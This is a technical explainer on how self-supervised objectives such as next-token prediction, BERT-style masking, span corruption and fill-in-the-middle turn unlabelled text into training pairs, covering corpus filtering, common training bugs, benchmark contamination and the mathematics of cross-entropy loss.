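# Masked-token and next-token prediction: how unlabelled text becomes training pairs for language models, and what the loss does and does not reward

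## Background: language models, labels and self-supervision

A language model is a function that takes a piece of text, the context, and returns a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. For the context "The cat sat on the", a model might return 0.2 for "mat", 0.1 for "floor", 0.00001 for "parliament", and a probability for each of the tens of thousands of other tokens. The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, defined the function with these two constraints, using whole words as tokens.

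The function deals with one position at a time, but multiplication extends it to whole sentences:

P(w₁, w₂, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 as a first word, "cat" 0.01 after "The", and "sat" 0.1 after "The cat". The three-word opening then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.00005. The same function can also generate text. A program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and calls the function again on the longer text, repeating until it has a paragraph. A second family of models also outputs probabilities for a missing token, but uses the text on both sides of it as context.

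The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes them in small steps so that the probabilities fit a body of text better. The largest current models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and some have more than a trillion.

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the longest, fits the parameters to a very large collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If that text is a question, the base model may answer it, but it may equally add four more questions, because many documents are lists of questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant by training it on instructions, preferences or rewards.

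### Where labels come from

To adjust a model's parameters, a training procedure needs something to compare the model's output with. This is usually a label, which gives the correct output for a particular input. The input and its label form a training pair.

In supervised learning, people write the labels. For example, someone reads a film review (the input) and marks it "positive" (the label). The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard test for language systems in the 2010s, consists of sentences labelled this way.

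Unsupervised learning uses no labels. A standard example is clustering, which linguists and engineers applied to words well before neural networks became dominant. A clustering algorithm sorts the vocabulary into classes according to the words that tend to appear near each word. It may put "Monday" in a class with "Tuesday" even though nobody defined a class of weekdays. Since the algorithm has no correct answer to match, people judge the grouping by how useful they find it.

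Self-supervised learning takes the labels from the data. Remove "mat" from "The cat sat on the mat", and the remaining words are the input while "mat" is the label. From the point of view of the training procedure this is ordinary supervised learning, with an input, a correct output and an error to reduce. Only the supplier of the label has changed. (Readers who go back to the papers of 2018 will find the word "unsupervised" for this procedure, since no annotator took part.)

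Self-supervision was attractive mostly because labelling data by hand takes time and money. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the 2018 paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-1, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues started from the problem that most deep learning methods needed large amounts of hand-labelled data. Many subject areas had very little of it, but unlabelled text was abundant.

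Their annotated datasets ranged from 2,490 examples, for one test of whether one sentence follows from another, to about 550,000 for the largest test of the same skill. For pretraining they used BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) put its size at 800 million words in *BERT*, the paper that introduced Google's model of that name. If nearly every word can serve once as a label, the books supply well over a thousand labels for each one in the largest annotated dataset. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of raw text, because the label "the" carries far less information than a judgement that two sentences contradict each other, but the labels in the books required no work beyond collecting the text.

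Radford and colleagues tested whether pretraining on raw text helps with annotated tasks by training the same network on those tasks alone. Without pretraining, its average score across eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9, but the effect varied widely by task. The score fell from 82.0 to 30.9 on judging how similar two sentences are, and from 91.3 to 84.0 on sentiment. On the task with 2,490 examples, where one might expect pretraining to help most, it added about two points, and the resulting 56% was still below an older system's 61.7%.

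### From guessing letters to GPT-1 and BERT

The idea of hiding part of a text and asking for the missing part is much older than these systems, and the people who first used it were not trying to build a machine that writes.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated how much information a letter of English carries on average. He measured it in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. He began with counts. Letter frequencies alone gave 4.14 bits per letter. Taking the preceding letter into account lowered the figure to 3.56, and using the preceding two lowered it to about 3.3. Published tables did not cover longer sequences, so Shannon used people, who have absorbed the statistics of their language without counting.

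In one of Shannon's experiments, a subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and was told the right answer after each miss. The subject got 89 of 129 characters right, including spaces. The errors were mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. In another version, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and the first guess was correct for 79 of 102 characters. More context helped: the first guess was right 36 times in 100 when the subject knew the two preceding letters, and 80 times in 100 when the subject knew the preceding hundred. From results like these, Shannon estimated that English has about one bit of entropy per letter once long-range structure is taken into account, though he warned that such figures become more erratic for longer stretches of text.

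He also ran the exercise in reverse, asking subjects to guess the letter before a known stretch of text. They found this much harder but scored only slightly worse, getting 66 of 101 letters right on the first guess, compared with 70 going forwards.

The way Shannon scored guesses is the part of his method most relevant to the later history. Each guess could be checked against the printed text, so he did not need a linguist to grade it.

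Wilson Taylor's *Cloze Procedure* (1953) offered journalism researchers a new way to measure how readable a text is. They delete words from a passage and see how many of them readers can restore. If most readers can fill the gaps, the text is easy. The software researcher Andy Matuschak, in notes on the paper, traces the name to "closure", the term in Gestalt psychology for the tendency to complete a familiar pattern, such as a circle with a piece missing. He also stresses that Taylor deleted words at random, a detail that later users of the word "cloze" often drop. Teachers choose the blanks in a school examination to test particular pieces of knowledge, but random deletion doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which words matter. A computer can therefore run the procedure over any amount of text.

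By the early 2000s, engineers had been building statistical models of the next word for decades, mainly for speech recognition and translation. Their standard tool was the n-gram model, a table of how often each word follows each short run of words, typically two words long. But most long word sequences never occur in the training text, however large it is. A full table for ten consecutive words from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need about 10⁵⁰ entries. In their 2003 paper, Bengio and colleagues asked how a model can give a sensible probability to a sentence that never appeared in its training text.

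Bengio and colleagues gave the example that if the training text contains "The cat is walking in the bedroom", then "A dog was running in a room" should also become more probable, because each word in the second sentence plays a similar role to its counterpart in the first. An n-gram table can't capture this because it treats "cat" and "dog" as separate entries with nothing in common. Bengio and colleagues instead gave each word a vector, a list of 30 to 100 numbers, for a vocabulary of around 17,000 words. A neural network turned the vectors of the preceding words into probabilities for the next one. Training adjusted the vectors and the network together to raise the probability of the words that actually came next. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, and because the network's output varies smoothly with its input, training on one sentence also raises the probability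 of many similar sentences. The network clearly outperformed the best n-gram models on two collections of text, but it required more computation because each prediction needed a score for every word in the vocabulary.

A decade later, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues made good word vectors the goal and prediction the means of producing them. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), the paper behind the word2vec software, they sought to learn these vectors from billions of words with a manageable amount of computation. *A Survey of Neural Network Techniques for Feature Extraction from Text* (2017) describes the two variants, one that predicts a word from the words before and after it and one that predicts the surrounding words from a single word. According to *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013), a companion paper, the first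 is faster and suits large collections, while the second gives better vectors when there is little training text. Simple arithmetic on the vectors captured some relations of meaning. For example, the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" roughly matched the difference between those for "king" and "queen". The group later published vectors for 1.4 million named entities, trained on more than 100 billion words.

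A word2vec vector is fixed, so "running" has the same one in "running a company" and "running a marathon". Radford and colleagues saw this as the limit of word vectors, which transfer knowledge about words, and wanted to transfer more than that. In 2018 it was unclear which training objective would do so. Researchers had tried next-word prediction, translation and discourse coherence, and each did best on different tasks. GPT-1 used next-token prediction to train a transformer, a type of neural network that can draw on all the earlier tokens in its window. After pretraining on the books and a short further round of training on each annotated task, it set new records on 9 of 12 datasets.

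They hypothesized that this works because predicting text well draws on many of the skills that the annotated tasks test. In one check, they added the word "very" to the end of a review and compared the probabilities that the pretrained model gave to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. They took the more probable word as the model's classification of the review. The model had not yet been trained on any sentiment labels, but its results on such improvised tests rose steadily as pretraining went on.

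Devlin and colleagues objected that GPT-1 reads only from left to right, so it represents each token without regard to anything that comes after it. They thought this was a handicap for understanding sentences and could be a serious one for tasks such as finding the answer to a question inside a passage. To train a network that uses the text on both sides of a token at once, they hid a random selection of tokens and had the network predict them from everything still visible. They credited the idea to Taylor's cloze test, a 1953 test of a text's readability.

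### Correct about the text, false about the world

Shannon's subjects guessed letters in a text, and Taylor's readers guessed missing words. In both cases, a guess was correct if it matched the original. GPT-1 and BERT use the same strict standard, which depends only on the text.

An annotator can mislabel an example, such as by marking a scathing review "positive", and a second reader can catch the error. A label taken from the text cannot be wrong in this way, because it only records which token appeared at a given position. It is correct even if the author was mistaken, lying or writing fiction. GPT-1's pretraining books, for example, included adventure, fantasy and romance. If one of them says that a dragon landed on a tower, "tower" is the correct label for that position, even though the event never happened.

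Fiction can usually be recognised from the surrounding text, but factual errors are harder to spot. Suppose one web page reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and another reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Cutting each sentence before its last word gives two training pairs with the same input but different labels. Both labels accurately record what somebody wrote, and nothing in either pair marks the second sentence as false.

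## Turning raw text into labelled pairs

The two web pages about Australia's capital gave one training pair each, because each was cut only before its last word. A training program gets far more pairs from the same text. It first splits the text into tokens.

Devlin and colleagues use the words "penguins are flightless birds" in one of their examples. BERT's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, divides them into six: penguin, s, are, flight, less and birds. The full stop at the end of the sentence is a seventh. Common words have their own tokens and rarer words are split into pieces, so a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens can cover nearly all English text. The tokeniser then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, and the model works only with these numbers.

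### Next-token pairs

For next-token prediction, every token after the first serves once as a label, and the tokens before it are the input.

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| penguin | s |
| penguin s | are |
| penguin s are | flight |
| penguin s are flight | less |
| penguin s are flight less | birds |
| penguin s are flight less birds | . |

Seven tokens give six pairs, since the first token has nothing before it. Some programs put a boundary marker at the start of each document, which gives the first token a context too. Some pairs are much harder to predict than others. Hundreds of words could follow "penguins are", but after "penguins are flight" the token "less" is close to certain.

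In practice, programs get these six rows by taking two copies of the sequence, dropping the last token from one and the first token from the other, and lining them up, without writing out each row.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | penguin | s | are | flight | less | birds |
| Label | s | are | flight | less | birds | . |

The label at each position is the input at the next position. The transformer processes all six input tokens in one pass and returns a set of probabilities for each position.

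This arrangement would fail without one precaution. A transformer computes its output at each position as a weighted average over positions in the sequence, so the output at "are" could draw on "flight", which is exactly the label there. A causal attention mask blocks this. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced Google's T5 model, gives the average as

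yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

where xⱼ is the entry at position j and wᵢⱼ is the weight it receives in the output at position i. The causal mask sets wᵢⱼ to zero whenever j is greater than i. At position 3, "penguin", "s" and "are" keep their weights, while "flight", "less" and "birds" get zero. Every layer of the network applies the same rule, so later tokens can't influence the output by a roundabout route either. The output at position 3 is therefore the same as if the text had stopped after "penguins are", and one pass does the work of six.

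The context at each position always consists of the original tokens, not the model's predictions. Even if the model gave "flight" a tiny probability at position 3, the input at position 4 is still "flight". Researchers call this teacher forcing. It allows the model to process all positions in a single pass, because no input depends on the model's output at an earlier position.

### Masked-token pairs

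Masked-token prediction uses the text on both sides of a token, so a causal mask is no help in keeping the label out of the input. Devlin and colleagues point out that in a network of several layers with access to both sides, each word could indirectly "see itself", and predicting it would be trivial. BERT's training program removes the label from the input instead. It does this with a mask symbol, an extra entry in the vocabulary that takes the place of a hidden token. (The symbol has nothing to do with the attention mask, which cuts connections inside the network and leaves the text alone.)

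The program selects 15% of the positions at random, or about one of the seven tokens. If it selects "flight", the label is always "flight", but the input can take three forms. The black square stands for the mask symbol.

| How often | Input | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | penguin s are ■ less birds . | flight |
| 10% | penguin s are apple less birds . | flight |
| 10% | penguin s are flight less birds . | flight |

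Only the selected position counts towards the loss. The other six tokens are context and give no pairs on this pass.

Devlin and colleagues used the mask symbol at only 80% of the selected positions because it never appears in the text on which people later use the model, and they wanted to reduce this mismatch between training and use. A visible token may be a random replacement, and nothing in the input shows which positions the program selected, so the model has to infer from context what belongs at every position. Random replacements make up only 1.5% of all tokens (10% of 15%), which Devlin and colleagues judged too few to do any harm.

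The unchanged tokens leave the label in the input. Their purpose is to tie the model's representation of each position to the word that is actually there. Without them, every visible token at a selected position would be random, so training would teach the model that a visible token is almost never the answer.

BERT's program ignores word boundaries when it selects tokens. In the example, it hides "flight" but leaves "less" visible, so "flight" is much easier to predict than it would be if the whole word were hidden.

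BERT's pretraining used a second kind of label that needed no annotator. Each training example joined two passages, and the model had to predict whether the second had followed the first in the original document, as it did in half of the examples. The final model got 97–98% of these predictions right. Several later models were trained without this task.

Masked-token prediction can also be done without the 80/10/10 mixture. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2025) describes a simpler version in which a placeholder replaces every selected token, at masking rates from 20% to 50% (which rate works best depends on the model and the task). If the program selects positions 1 and 3 of a five-token text, the input is (■, x₂, ■, x₄, x₅) and the labels are x₁ and x₃. Both predictions use the same input, so neither hidden token can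 serve as context for the other. If "flight" and "less" were both hidden, the model would have to predict each half of the word without access to the other.

### Hiding longer stretches

Span corruption, the method used to pretrain T5, has the model produce the hidden tokens one after another. The program drops 15% of the tokens at random and replaces each unbroken run of dropped tokens with a single numbered marker. The label lists each marker followed by the tokens it replaced, and ends with one more marker. If the program drops "flight" and "less", the input becomes "penguin s are ① birds ." and the label becomes "① flight less ②".

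One part of T5 processes the input on both sides of the gap, and the other generates the label from left to right under a causal mask, so the model can use "flight" when it predicts "less". One marker can stand for a run of any length, so the model also has to predict where the gap ends. T5's developers limited the label to the dropped tokens, rather than the whole sentence, because shorter labels need less computation.

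The format affects how the model behaves after training. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out that a model trained only on span corruption has never received natural text as input, because every input contains markers, and that every label it has learnt to produce begins with a marker. The paper's remedy was to train the model further on continuing ordinary text.

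Fill-in-the-middle gets a similar result from a model with only a causal mask. The program cuts a document at two random points and moves the middle to the end. Markers introduce each piece:

(prefix) penguin s are (suffix) birds . (middle) flight less

The model then trains on the rearranged sequence with ordinary next-token prediction. When it reaches "flight", the words from both sides of the gap are already in its left-hand context. This especially helps programmers because they often insert code into the middle of an existing file.

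Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, kept all three pieces as labels, not only the middle. To see whether the rearrangement harms ordinary prediction, they trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with half of the documents rearranged and with none. They did this separately on natural language and code, using 100 billion tokens for each model. The loss on ordinary left-to-right text was essentially the same with and without rearrangement, even though the models trained with it had received only half of the documents in their original order. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report still using the method in *Olmo 3*, where they rearranged half of the code documents from one source in a late stage of training.

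| Objective | What the program hides | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | everything after the current position | the next token |
| Masked-token prediction | scattered single tokens | the original token at each selected position |
| Span corruption | runs of tokens | the dropped runs, with their markers |
| Fill-in-the-middle | everything after the current position, in a rearranged text | the next token of the rearranged text |

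### How many pairs a document gives

A document of 1,000 tokens gives 999 next-token pairs. One pass at BERT's masking rate gives about 150 masked pairs. In about 120 of these, the mask symbol replaces the original token, in about 15 a random token does, and in about 15 the token is unchanged. A length of 1,000 tokens is realistic, since *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering pretraining text as a safeguard, used about 500 billion tokens from 409,935,485 web documents, or roughly 1,200 tokens each.

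On further passes over the same document, next-token prediction produces the same 999 pairs, because each token has only one left-hand context. But masked-token prediction can select new positions, and even when it selects an old one, the other masked positions have changed, so the input is different. BERT's training made about 40 passes over its text, or about 6,000 scored predictions for a document of 1,000 tokens.

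According to *RoBERTa* (2019), a re-examination of BERT's training, the original BERT program chose the masks once, in advance, for ten copies of the data, so over 40 passes the model trained on each masked version four times. The chance that ten random selections of 15% all miss a given token is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.2, so roughly a fifth of the tokens in BERT's training text never served as labels. Fresh masks on each pass would have reduced that share to under 0.2%.

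The missing fifth seems to have made little difference. *RoBERTa* compared fixed and fresh masks. Fresh masks scored 78.7 against 78.3 for fixed masks on a question-answering test, 92.9 against 92.5 on sentiment, and 84.0 against 84.3 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Fresh masks were still preferable because they were more efficient.

Neither count is a number of independent examples. The 999 next-token pairs come from one author writing about one subject, and each input is the previous input plus one token. A model would usually learn more from another thousand tokens on a different subject than from a second pass over these.

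Developers of large models now have enough text to train with few repeat passes. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the Allen Institute for AI trained the one-billion and seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 on a single pass over 4 trillion tokens, and the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, on one and a half passes.

### Choosing the text

Making pairs from text is mechanical, but assembling the text is not, and most developers of large models disclose little about how they do it. The institute behind Olmo 3 is an exception, because it released the training text together with the models. To build that text, Ettinger and colleagues started with 104 web snapshots from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies public web pages, and used about one page in eighty.

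| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl snapshots up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters, English only | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The rule-based filters remove spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, pages full of symbols, and repetitive pages. A small classifier then identifies the language. None of these steps checks whether a page's claims are true.

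Removing copies reduces how often training repeats the same pairs. A page that appears a thousand times contributes each of its pairs a thousand times. Two-thirds of the pages that survived the filters were exact copies of others. The next stage removed pages that differed only in details such as a header or footer. The last stage removed another 14% of the text by cutting passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across pages. Ettinger and colleagues note that removing copies has a drawback, since pages with many copies tend to be somewhat better than pages with few.

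They later put some of the repetition back, but only for pages they had picked. They used a classifier to score every page for quality, and sorted the pages into 24 topics with 20 quality bands each. In one example schedule, the worst 40% of a topic's pages are dropped and the best 5% appear seven times. The classifier learnt to judge quality from examples, with collections of instructions, explanations and chatbot conversations as the good text and ordinary web pages as the bad, so a page scores well if it resembles a helpful answer.

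To set the proportions of topics in the training text, researchers trained many small models, each on a different mix, and measured how well each predicted the answers to benchmark tasks. The best mix contained far more science, technology and software than the web does. When they trained larger models on it, scores fell slightly on 13 of 54 tasks, but the average improved.

The finished corpus has 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% come from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from computer code. Most of the rest is mathematics. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together contribute 2.5 billion tokens, or 0.04%.

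The choice of tokeniser can also determine which languages a model can handle. T5's developers built a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens from ten parts English text to one part each of German, French and Romanian, because they planned to test translation between English and those three. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* acknowledges that the model can process only this fixed set of languages. The tokeniser also determines which pairs a text produces. If "flightless" had been a single token, the easy pair with the label "less" would not exist.

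Training programs usually join documents end to end, with an end-of-text token between them, and cut the result into pieces of equal length. A piece may contain the end of a recipe followed by the start of a court judgment. Unless the attention mask blocks connections between documents, the recipe becomes context for predicting the judgment. Ettinger and colleagues block these connections when they train on long texts. Cutting also means that a token just after a cut loses the context it had in the original document. Bavarian and colleagues found that cutting could remove the whole prefix or suffix of a rearranged document, leaving the model to fill a gap with the text on one side missing. They got better results by cutting first and rearranging afterwards.

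### Is this really "without human annotation"?

No annotator read "penguins are flight" and wrote down "less" as the next token, so in that sense it is accurate to describe self-supervised learning as training without human labels. That description is much less accurate when applied to how a modern corpus is made.

Human judgements affect the training text at several points, often indirectly. According to *OLMo-Detect*, the code in OLMo 2's corpus comes only from GitHub projects with at least two stars, which users give to show approval. People wrote or checked the answers to the benchmark tasks used to determine Olmo 3's mix of topics. Ettinger and colleagues also used annotators directly, to help decide which kinds of PDF belong in the corpus. For example, a conference paper gives names and employers because its authors want readers to know them, but a bank statement with the same details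 should be excluded.

Annotated data also goes into the corpus itself. After the main stage of pretraining, Olmo 3's developers trained it on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, a stage they call midtraining. Five per cent of this material came from Flan, a collection that turns older annotated datasets into written questions and answers. An annotator's label for a pair of sentences becomes part of the text, and the model learns to predict its tokens like any others.

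The text may also come from a language model instead of a person. Sources that Ettinger and colleagues class as synthetic supply about 57% of the midtraining tokens. For one of these sources, an OpenAI model rewrote Reddit discussions as multiple-choice questions, so the labels in the resulting pairs are another language model's output.

Self-supervision removes the need for an annotator to label each pair, but people still decide what is worth predicting. They now make these decisions for billions of documents at a time, mostly through rules and classifiers, which is cheaper but makes the decisions harder to inspect. An outsider can check whether "positive" is the right label for a film review, but judging a quality score's effect on three billion pages requires training models with and without it.

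### Errors that spoil the pairs

No one looks at individual pairs, so a mistake in the program can affect all of them. Some mistakes are visible in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The loss is high when the model gives the labels low probabilities. Other mistakes become apparent only when someone uses or tests the model.

If the label is visible in the input, the loss falls too far. Without a causal mask, the model can copy each label from the next position, and the loss soon drops towards zero. A predictor that couldn't see the labels could not achieve that on unfamiliar text. Even Shannon's subject missed 40 of 129 characters. A model trained this way produces nonsense when it has to generate text, because there is no next token to copy. Forgetting to shift the labels also drives the loss towards zero, but the model learns to repeat its last token. Shifting them twice,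 which happens when two parts of a program each do it once, trains the model to skip a token, and the loss stays too high.

Smaller leaks are harder to spot because they lower the loss only a little, which looks just like good learning. *DEPTH* (2024) describes a model that learns to restore the order of shuffled sentences while also filling in gaps. T5 numbers its gap markers in the same order every time, so the model could have used the numbers to work out where each sentence had stood. *DEPTH* therefore numbers the markers at random.

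Padding can also make the loss misleading. Programs add padding tokens to the shorter sequences in a batch so that all of them have the same length. If the padding counts as labels, the model quickly learns that padding follows padding and predicts those positions correctly almost every time. If 40% of a batch is padding with a loss near zero, and the loss on the real text is 3.0, the reported average will be about 1.8. That average will also vary with the lengths of the documents in each batch, even when the model hasn't changed.

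The usual fix is to leave padding out of the loss, but this can also exclude the real end-of-text token, because many programs use that token as padding. The model then never learns to stop, yet the loss hardly changes because each document has only one true ending. Bavarian and colleagues stress that training must always include this token, because in fill-in-the-middle it signals that the new text has joined up with the text that follows.

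Misplaced special tokens in training text can ruin a model's test score without reducing its ability. Ettinger and colleagues tried adding conversations to the midtraining text, including the special tokens that separate speakers in a chatbot. The model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 49.43 to 0. The model had learnt to produce these tokens in its answers, which mostly prevented the grading program from reading them. When the same layout was written in ordinary characters, the score was 46.02. They removed the special tokens and separated the messages with blank lines instead.

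A few thousand test questions in a corpus of 100 billion tokens are too small a share to visibly change the loss. Test scores can reveal their effect but can also mislead. Ettinger and colleagues searched the midtraining text for sequences of words that matched their benchmarks and found entire test sets, many of them in collections published by other researchers, such as Flan. They then trained one model on the original text and another on a cleaned version. The model trained on the original text scored substantially higher on two reading tests, DROP and SQuAD, and on a mathematics test, Minerva. Some of that difference may come from legitimate practice, because the cleaning also removed the benchmarks' training questions, including more than 60,000 from DROP.

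Contamination did not raise scores on the other benchmarks. Scores on a set of hard programming problems were close to zero with or without it. On GSM8K, which had leaked in full, the model trained on the cleaned text did better. Marin, another open model, had shown the same result, which its developers attributed to the leaked copies being formatted differently from the test questions.

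## Scoring a prediction: the loss and what it teaches

Many of these errors change the loss, which for language models is the cross-entropy loss. For a single training pair, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label:

loss = −ln q(label)

The loss is measured in nats when it uses the natural logarithm, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the model gives the label a probability of 1, the loss is 0. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.693 nats, and at 0.01 it is 4.605. Each halving of the probability adds 0.693 nats. A probability of 0 would make the loss infinite.

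### A vocabulary of four words

Suppose the whole vocabulary is "floor", "mat", "chair" and "roof", the context is "The cat sat on the", and the label is "mat". The model gives "mat" a probability of 0.3, so the loss is −ln 0.3, or 1.204 nats.

| Word | Probability | Target | Gradient on raw score | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| floor | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| mat | 0.3 | 1 | −0.7 | 0.56 |
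| chair | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| roof | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The network doesn't output probabilities directly. Its last layer gives every word a raw score z, which can be any number, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Putting this into the loss gives −z(label) + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The gradient measures how fast the loss rises as a score rises. It is q − 1 for the label and q for every other word, which in both cases is the probability the model gave minus the probability it should have given. Jackson, who explains the result on his website, points out that mean squared error, the standard loss for predicting quantities, has a gradient of the same form.

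Training moves each score against its gradient. The score for "mat" rises in proportion to 0.7, the difference between its probability and 1. Each of the other scores falls in proportion to its token's probability, so "floor" falls the most. The last column of the table shows the result of subtracting the whole gradient from the scores once, which reduces the loss from 1.204 to 0.585. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes the parameters that produce the scores, not the scores directly. Because the same parameters produce the scores for other contexts, a step on this pair also slightly changes the prediction for "The dog lay on the".

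The correction shrinks as the prediction improves. Once the model gives "less" a probability of 0.99 after "penguins are flight", the gradient on that token's score is only −0.01, so further training on this pair changes the model very little.

### The loss over a whole text

For a text of N tokens, the next-token loss is the average over positions:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, uses the sum of the losses without dividing by N. Because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, this sum is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole text. If the words in the opening "The cat sat" have probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.1, their losses are 2.996, 4.605 and 2.303. These add up to 9.90, which is −ln 0.00005, and 0.00005 is the product of the three probabilities.

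In masked-token prediction, the average covers only M, the set of selected positions:

L = −(1/|M|) Σᵢ∈M ln q(xᵢ | x̃)

Here x̃ is the text after masking. Every prediction uses the same masked text, so multiplying the probabilities doesn't give the probability of the sentence. Masked and next-token losses also can't be compared directly, because a masked model usually has context on both sides of the gap.

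### How single labels teach a distribution

The update lowered the score for "floor", even though "The cat sat on the floor" is good English. Only one word counts as correct in each pair, so it may seem odd that the model ends up with sensible probabilities for several words.

Different training pairs can push a token's score in opposite directions. If token A follows a context seven times and token B follows it three times, and the model gives A a probability of 0.7, then each A label produces a gradient of −0.3 on A's score and each B label produces a gradient of 0.7. The totals are −2.1 and 2.1, so they cancel and A's score doesn't change.

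The loss gives the same answer. If q is the probability of A, the average loss over the ten pairs is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

Its slope is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7.

| Probability given to A | Average loss | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.611 | 0.778 |

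If A is the correct token seven times in ten, a model that always guesses A is 70% accurate whether it gives A a probability of 0.7 or 0.99, but its average loss is more than twice as high at 0.99. The loss therefore favours probabilities that match frequencies in the text, a property called calibration. Calibration also matters when those frequencies reflect false statements.

Most long contexts, however, occur only once, so the model has to pool evidence from similar contexts, as Bengio's network did. It could also memorise the one label that followed a context, which would bring the loss on that pair close to zero without improving its predictions on new text. Researchers therefore measure the loss on text kept out of training.

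### The floor

The last two columns of the table come from a general split of the loss. Let p(x) be the true probability that token x follows a context, and q(x) the model's. The expected loss is

−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

The two sides are equal because the terms in ln p(x) cancel. The first sum on the right is the entropy of the text in that context, which doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using q in place of p.

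The divergence can't be negative. Since ln t is never greater than t − 1, the sum Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σq − Σp, which is zero because q and p each sum to 1. The divergence is minus the first sum, so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only if q and p agree everywhere.

Entropy is therefore the lowest possible average loss. In the example, no model of any size can average below 0.611, because the context does not determine whether A or B comes next. Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter was an attempt to find this minimum for English.

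Nobody can calculate the floor for real text directly, because the true probabilities are unknown. Researchers estimate it by training models of different sizes and extrapolating. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the usual formula for a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L(N, D) = E + (N/N₀)^−α + (D/D₀)^−β

As the model and the data grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and leave E. The estimate of E depends on the curve keeping its shape beyond the largest model anyone has trained.

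Finzi and colleagues also argue that the floor in practice depends on computing power. A pseudorandom number generator produces digits from a short starting value. Anyone who has that value can reproduce every digit, but the digits look random to a predictor that lacks it and has limited computing time. The researchers count such digits as time-bounded entropy, which is whatever remains unpredictable to an observer with a given amount of computation. Reading direction matters for the same reason. A text has the same total entropy forwards or backwards, but language models learn English better from left to right.

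Papers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A model that spreads its probability evenly over k tokens has a perplexity of k. The prediction for "mat" has a perplexity of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and an average loss of 3.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20. Perplexity per token is comparable only between models with the same tokeniser. Splitting "flightless" into two tokens adds an easy pair, which lowers the average loss even if the model predicts the whole text no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes avoids this problem.

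### How much there is to learn from each label

Labelling a film review "positive" or "negative" supplies at most one bit of information, and less if most reviews are positive. Next-token prediction turns a 200-token review into 199 labels. At an average loss of 3.0 nats, or 4.3 bits, these labels carry about 860 bits that the model did not predict. Each one also gives a more detailed correction. With a vocabulary of 30,000, it raises one score and lowers 29,999 others, whereas a sentiment label adjusts only two.

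Most of those bits are of no lasting use. They record details such as which name the reviewer happened to mention, or the choice between "film" and "movie". Finzi and colleagues estimated that only a tiny fraction of the information in each of several datasets was structure that a model could learn. The fraction was largest for web text and smallest for a set of small photographs, where over 99% of the information was unpredictable detail. But even a small share of 860 bits can exceed the single bit in a sentiment label, and the bits concern everything the review mentions.

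The labels also test very different kinds of knowledge. Take these three blanks, with probabilities invented for illustration:

- "The letters from the bank ___ late." The label is "were". A model that goes by the nearest noun might give "were" 0.1 and "was" 0.4, for a loss of 2.30. To raise "were" to 0.4 and cut the loss to 0.92, it has to connect the verb with "letters", four words back.
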